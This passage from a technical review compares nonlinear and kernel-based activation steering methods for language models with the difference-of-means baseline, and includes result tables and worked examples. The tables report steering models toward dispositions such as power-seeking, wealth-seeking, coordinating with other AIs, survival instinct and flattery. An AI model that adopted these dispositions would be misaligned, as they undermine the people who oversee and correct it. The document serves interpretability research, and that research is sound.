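That conclusion does not follow from their formula, which divides a distance measured through the reconstructed activations by a distance in the compressed coordinates. The two distances may have different scales. If the activations lay on a straight line and each unit of the compressed coordinate corresponded to two units in activation space, every ratio would be 2 without any curvature. If the scale varied along the line, the ratios would vary too. The formula also increases distances where the autoencoders disagree.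 Measuring curvature would require expressing both distances in the same units.

The steering method does not depend on this measurement. It uses kernel PCA with the kernel

k(x, y) = (x·y + γ)ᵖ

where p is 2 or 3. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two activations are. This one is equivalent to describing each activation by products of its numbers as well as by the numbers themselves. For an activation with two numbers and p = 2, the description contains x₁, x₂, x₁², x₂² and x₁x₂.

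Curveball finds about 20 main directions of variation in this longer description and calculates the difference of means along them. To steer, it converts the current activation into these 20 coordinates, adds a multiple of the difference, and finds an activation that approximately matches the result. It then restores what the 20 coordinates left out. The same straight step in the longer description usually corresponds to a different step in activation space for each input. With p = 1, the method reduces to ordinary linear steering within the main directions.

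Raval and colleagues compared Curveball with the difference of means in two small models. For the first four concepts below, the numbers are percentage-point increases in the probability of the matching answer to a multiple-choice question. For the other four, they are increases in a judge's score out of 100.

| Concept | Curveball, Llama-3.2-1B | Linear, Llama-3.2-1B | Curveball, Phi-3.5-mini | Linear, Phi-3.5-mini |
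|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Accepting correction | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |

Curveball did better than linear steering in ten of the 16 comparisons, worse in five, and the same in one. Its largest advantage, 93.4 points against 2.1, raises doubts about the linear baseline. In Phi, linear steering raised the trait scores by 61 to 90 points but moved none of the multiple-choice behaviours by more than 3. The linear edits in the multiple-choice tests may have been too weak, since the two methods' strengths are measured in different units.

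In a simulation with points on spheres, Curveball's advantage grew as the curvature rose. But Raval and colleagues increased the curvature by making the sphere smaller, so a straight edit of a given length became larger relative to the sphere. In the simulation, Curveball also converted its coordinates back into an activation by averaging training points, which helps keep the result near the data. The simulation confirms that a long straight step leaves a small sphere, but it gives little information about ordinary edits in a language model.

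### Edits that depend on the input

Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Kernelized Activation Steering*, use a stricter comparison, in which they choose the layer and strength for every method on a separate set of questions. Their own method gives each activation x a score:

Π(x) = average of k(x, bⱼ) − average of k(x, aᵢ)

Here the bⱼ are stored activations with the desired behaviour and the aᵢ are stored activations without it. The edit moves x in the direction in which the score rises fastest, usually in a single step. If k(x, y) is the dot product x·y, this direction is the difference of means for every input. Abdullaev and colleagues instead use a bell-shaped kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), which gives more weight to stored activations close to x, so the direction of the edit depends on x.

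In a one-dimensional example, the activations without a behaviour are at 0, while half of those with it are at −1 and half at 1. The difference of means is zero, as it was for black and white discs in the Othello network, so adding any multiple of it does nothing. With σ = 1, however, the slope of the score is about 0.19 at x = 0.2 and −0.19 at x = −0.2, so the kernel edit moves the first activation towards 1 and the second towards −1.

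The experiment covered six behaviours in Gemma-2-9B, using multiple-choice questions. The results below are for prompts with an instruction that discouraged the behaviour. Each number is the average probability, in percent, of the answer that matches the behaviour.

| Behaviour | No edit | Difference of means | Curveball | Bell-shaped kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 8.7 | 39.5 | 27.5 | 40.2 |
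| Accepting correction | 0.1 | 33.8 | 35.1 | 43.5 |
| Hallucination | 24.0 | 44.0 | 26.0 | 55.0 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 1.3 | 49.6 | 51.4 | 58.5 |

For the other two behaviours, survival instinct and flattery, no method changed the probability by more than about half a percentage point. Making an edit curved or input-dependent is evidently not enough when steering at that layer has no effect.

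The bell-shaped kernel beat the tuned difference of means by 9 to 11 points on three behaviours and by less than 1 point on the fourth. Curveball was slightly ahead of the difference of means on two behaviours and well behind on the other two. Abdullaev and colleagues note that this may be unfair to Curveball, because they gave it 256 stored activations and its original tests used 1,500 to 2,000. CHaRS, whose edit also depends on the input, likewise beat the difference of means on two behaviours, accepting correction and immediate rewards, and lost on the other two.

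The gains are over a reasonable baseline, but each test set had only 50 questions. An approximate kernel using 64 of the stored activations scored 51.8% on accepting correction, compared with 43.5% for the exact kernel. That difference is almost as large as the exact kernel's advantage over the difference of means. If a cruder description of the data can work better, the improvement probably does not come from following the data's shape precisely.

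These results are also stronger evidence about the same-vector assumption than about the direction assumption. With a single step, each activation still moves in a straight line, and only the direction varies between inputs. The method would have the same advantage if a behaviour consisted of several groups, each with its own direction. This may be true of the datasets on which single vectors were unreliable.

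The same study applied the kernel method to FLUX.1-schnell, a text-to-image model. The experimenters took 512 image captions, added words describing a style, and compared the activations with those for the original captions. They then generated images from 60 other captions while steering towards a cyberpunk style. At most strengths, an automatic classifier detected the style more clearly than with Mean-AcT, a method that shifts activations by a difference of means. The images still matched their captions. However, the main comparison covers only one style, and equal settings may not produce edits of equal size in the two methods. The result is promising but does not establish that image models generally need input-dependent edits.

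Kernel methods require more computation than adding a vector because they compare the current activation with every stored one for each token. This extra computation can be small relative to the model's own. With 2,000 stored activations of 2,048 numbers each, one round of comparisons takes about four million multiplications, while a model with a billion parameters needs about a billion for each token. The data and tuning these methods require may matter more. Raval and colleagues generated thousands of examples for each concept and searched over the kernel's type, degree and constants for every combination of model, concept and layer.

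### The case for staying with straight edits

A difference of means needs only two groups of examples and has one number to adjust once the layer is chosen. A fitted curve needs an average for each value, which splits the same examples into more groups and makes each average noisier, so the curve may bend to fit the noise. With few examples, a straight line can be the better estimate even if the true shape is slightly curved.

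A straight edit is also accurate over short distances. The midpoint between two neighbouring days lies 90% of the radius from the circle's centre, compared with 22% for Monday and Thursday. For neighbouring months on a circle of twelve, the figure is 97%. An experimenter who has the averages can therefore move through them in short straight steps and stay close to the curve without having to fit it.

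A third option is to represent the concept with several numbers instead of one. For weekdays, the experimenter can train a linear probe with two readings, the horizontal and vertical positions on the circle, and patch both at once. Moving from Monday to Tuesday changes the readings by (−0.38, 0.78), and moving from Thursday to Friday changes them by (0, −0.87). The formula for the smallest edit with several readings, (Wᵀ)⁺δ, therefore gives a different edit for each starting day. The experimenter must know that the days form a circle to choose the targets, but the probe and the conversion from readings to activations remain linear.

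Manifold steering makes a similar assumption, since its curves lie in a 64-dimensional linear subspace. Curved representations therefore refute the claim that each concept has a single direction, but not the claim that each has a linear subspace of several dimensions. Seven weekday averages always fit in a six-dimensional flat space, so finding them in a 64-dimensional subspace is no evidence for the subspace claim. A plane that contains all seven is stronger evidence. Knowing the subspace also does not determine how to move within it. In the small recurrent networks that stored tokens by magnitude, there was a direction to edit along, but the size of the edit determined which token changed.

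For many behaviours, nobody knows what curve to fit. Wurgaft and colleagues name refusal, flattery and persuasion as untested cases, which have no agreed sequence of values like the days of the week. An experimenter could first check how far the average activations for several levels of a behaviour, such as five degrees of politeness, lie from the straight line between the extremes. If they lie far from it, the experimenter could then insert the middle average and the line's midpoint separately, and see which makes the model moderately polite.
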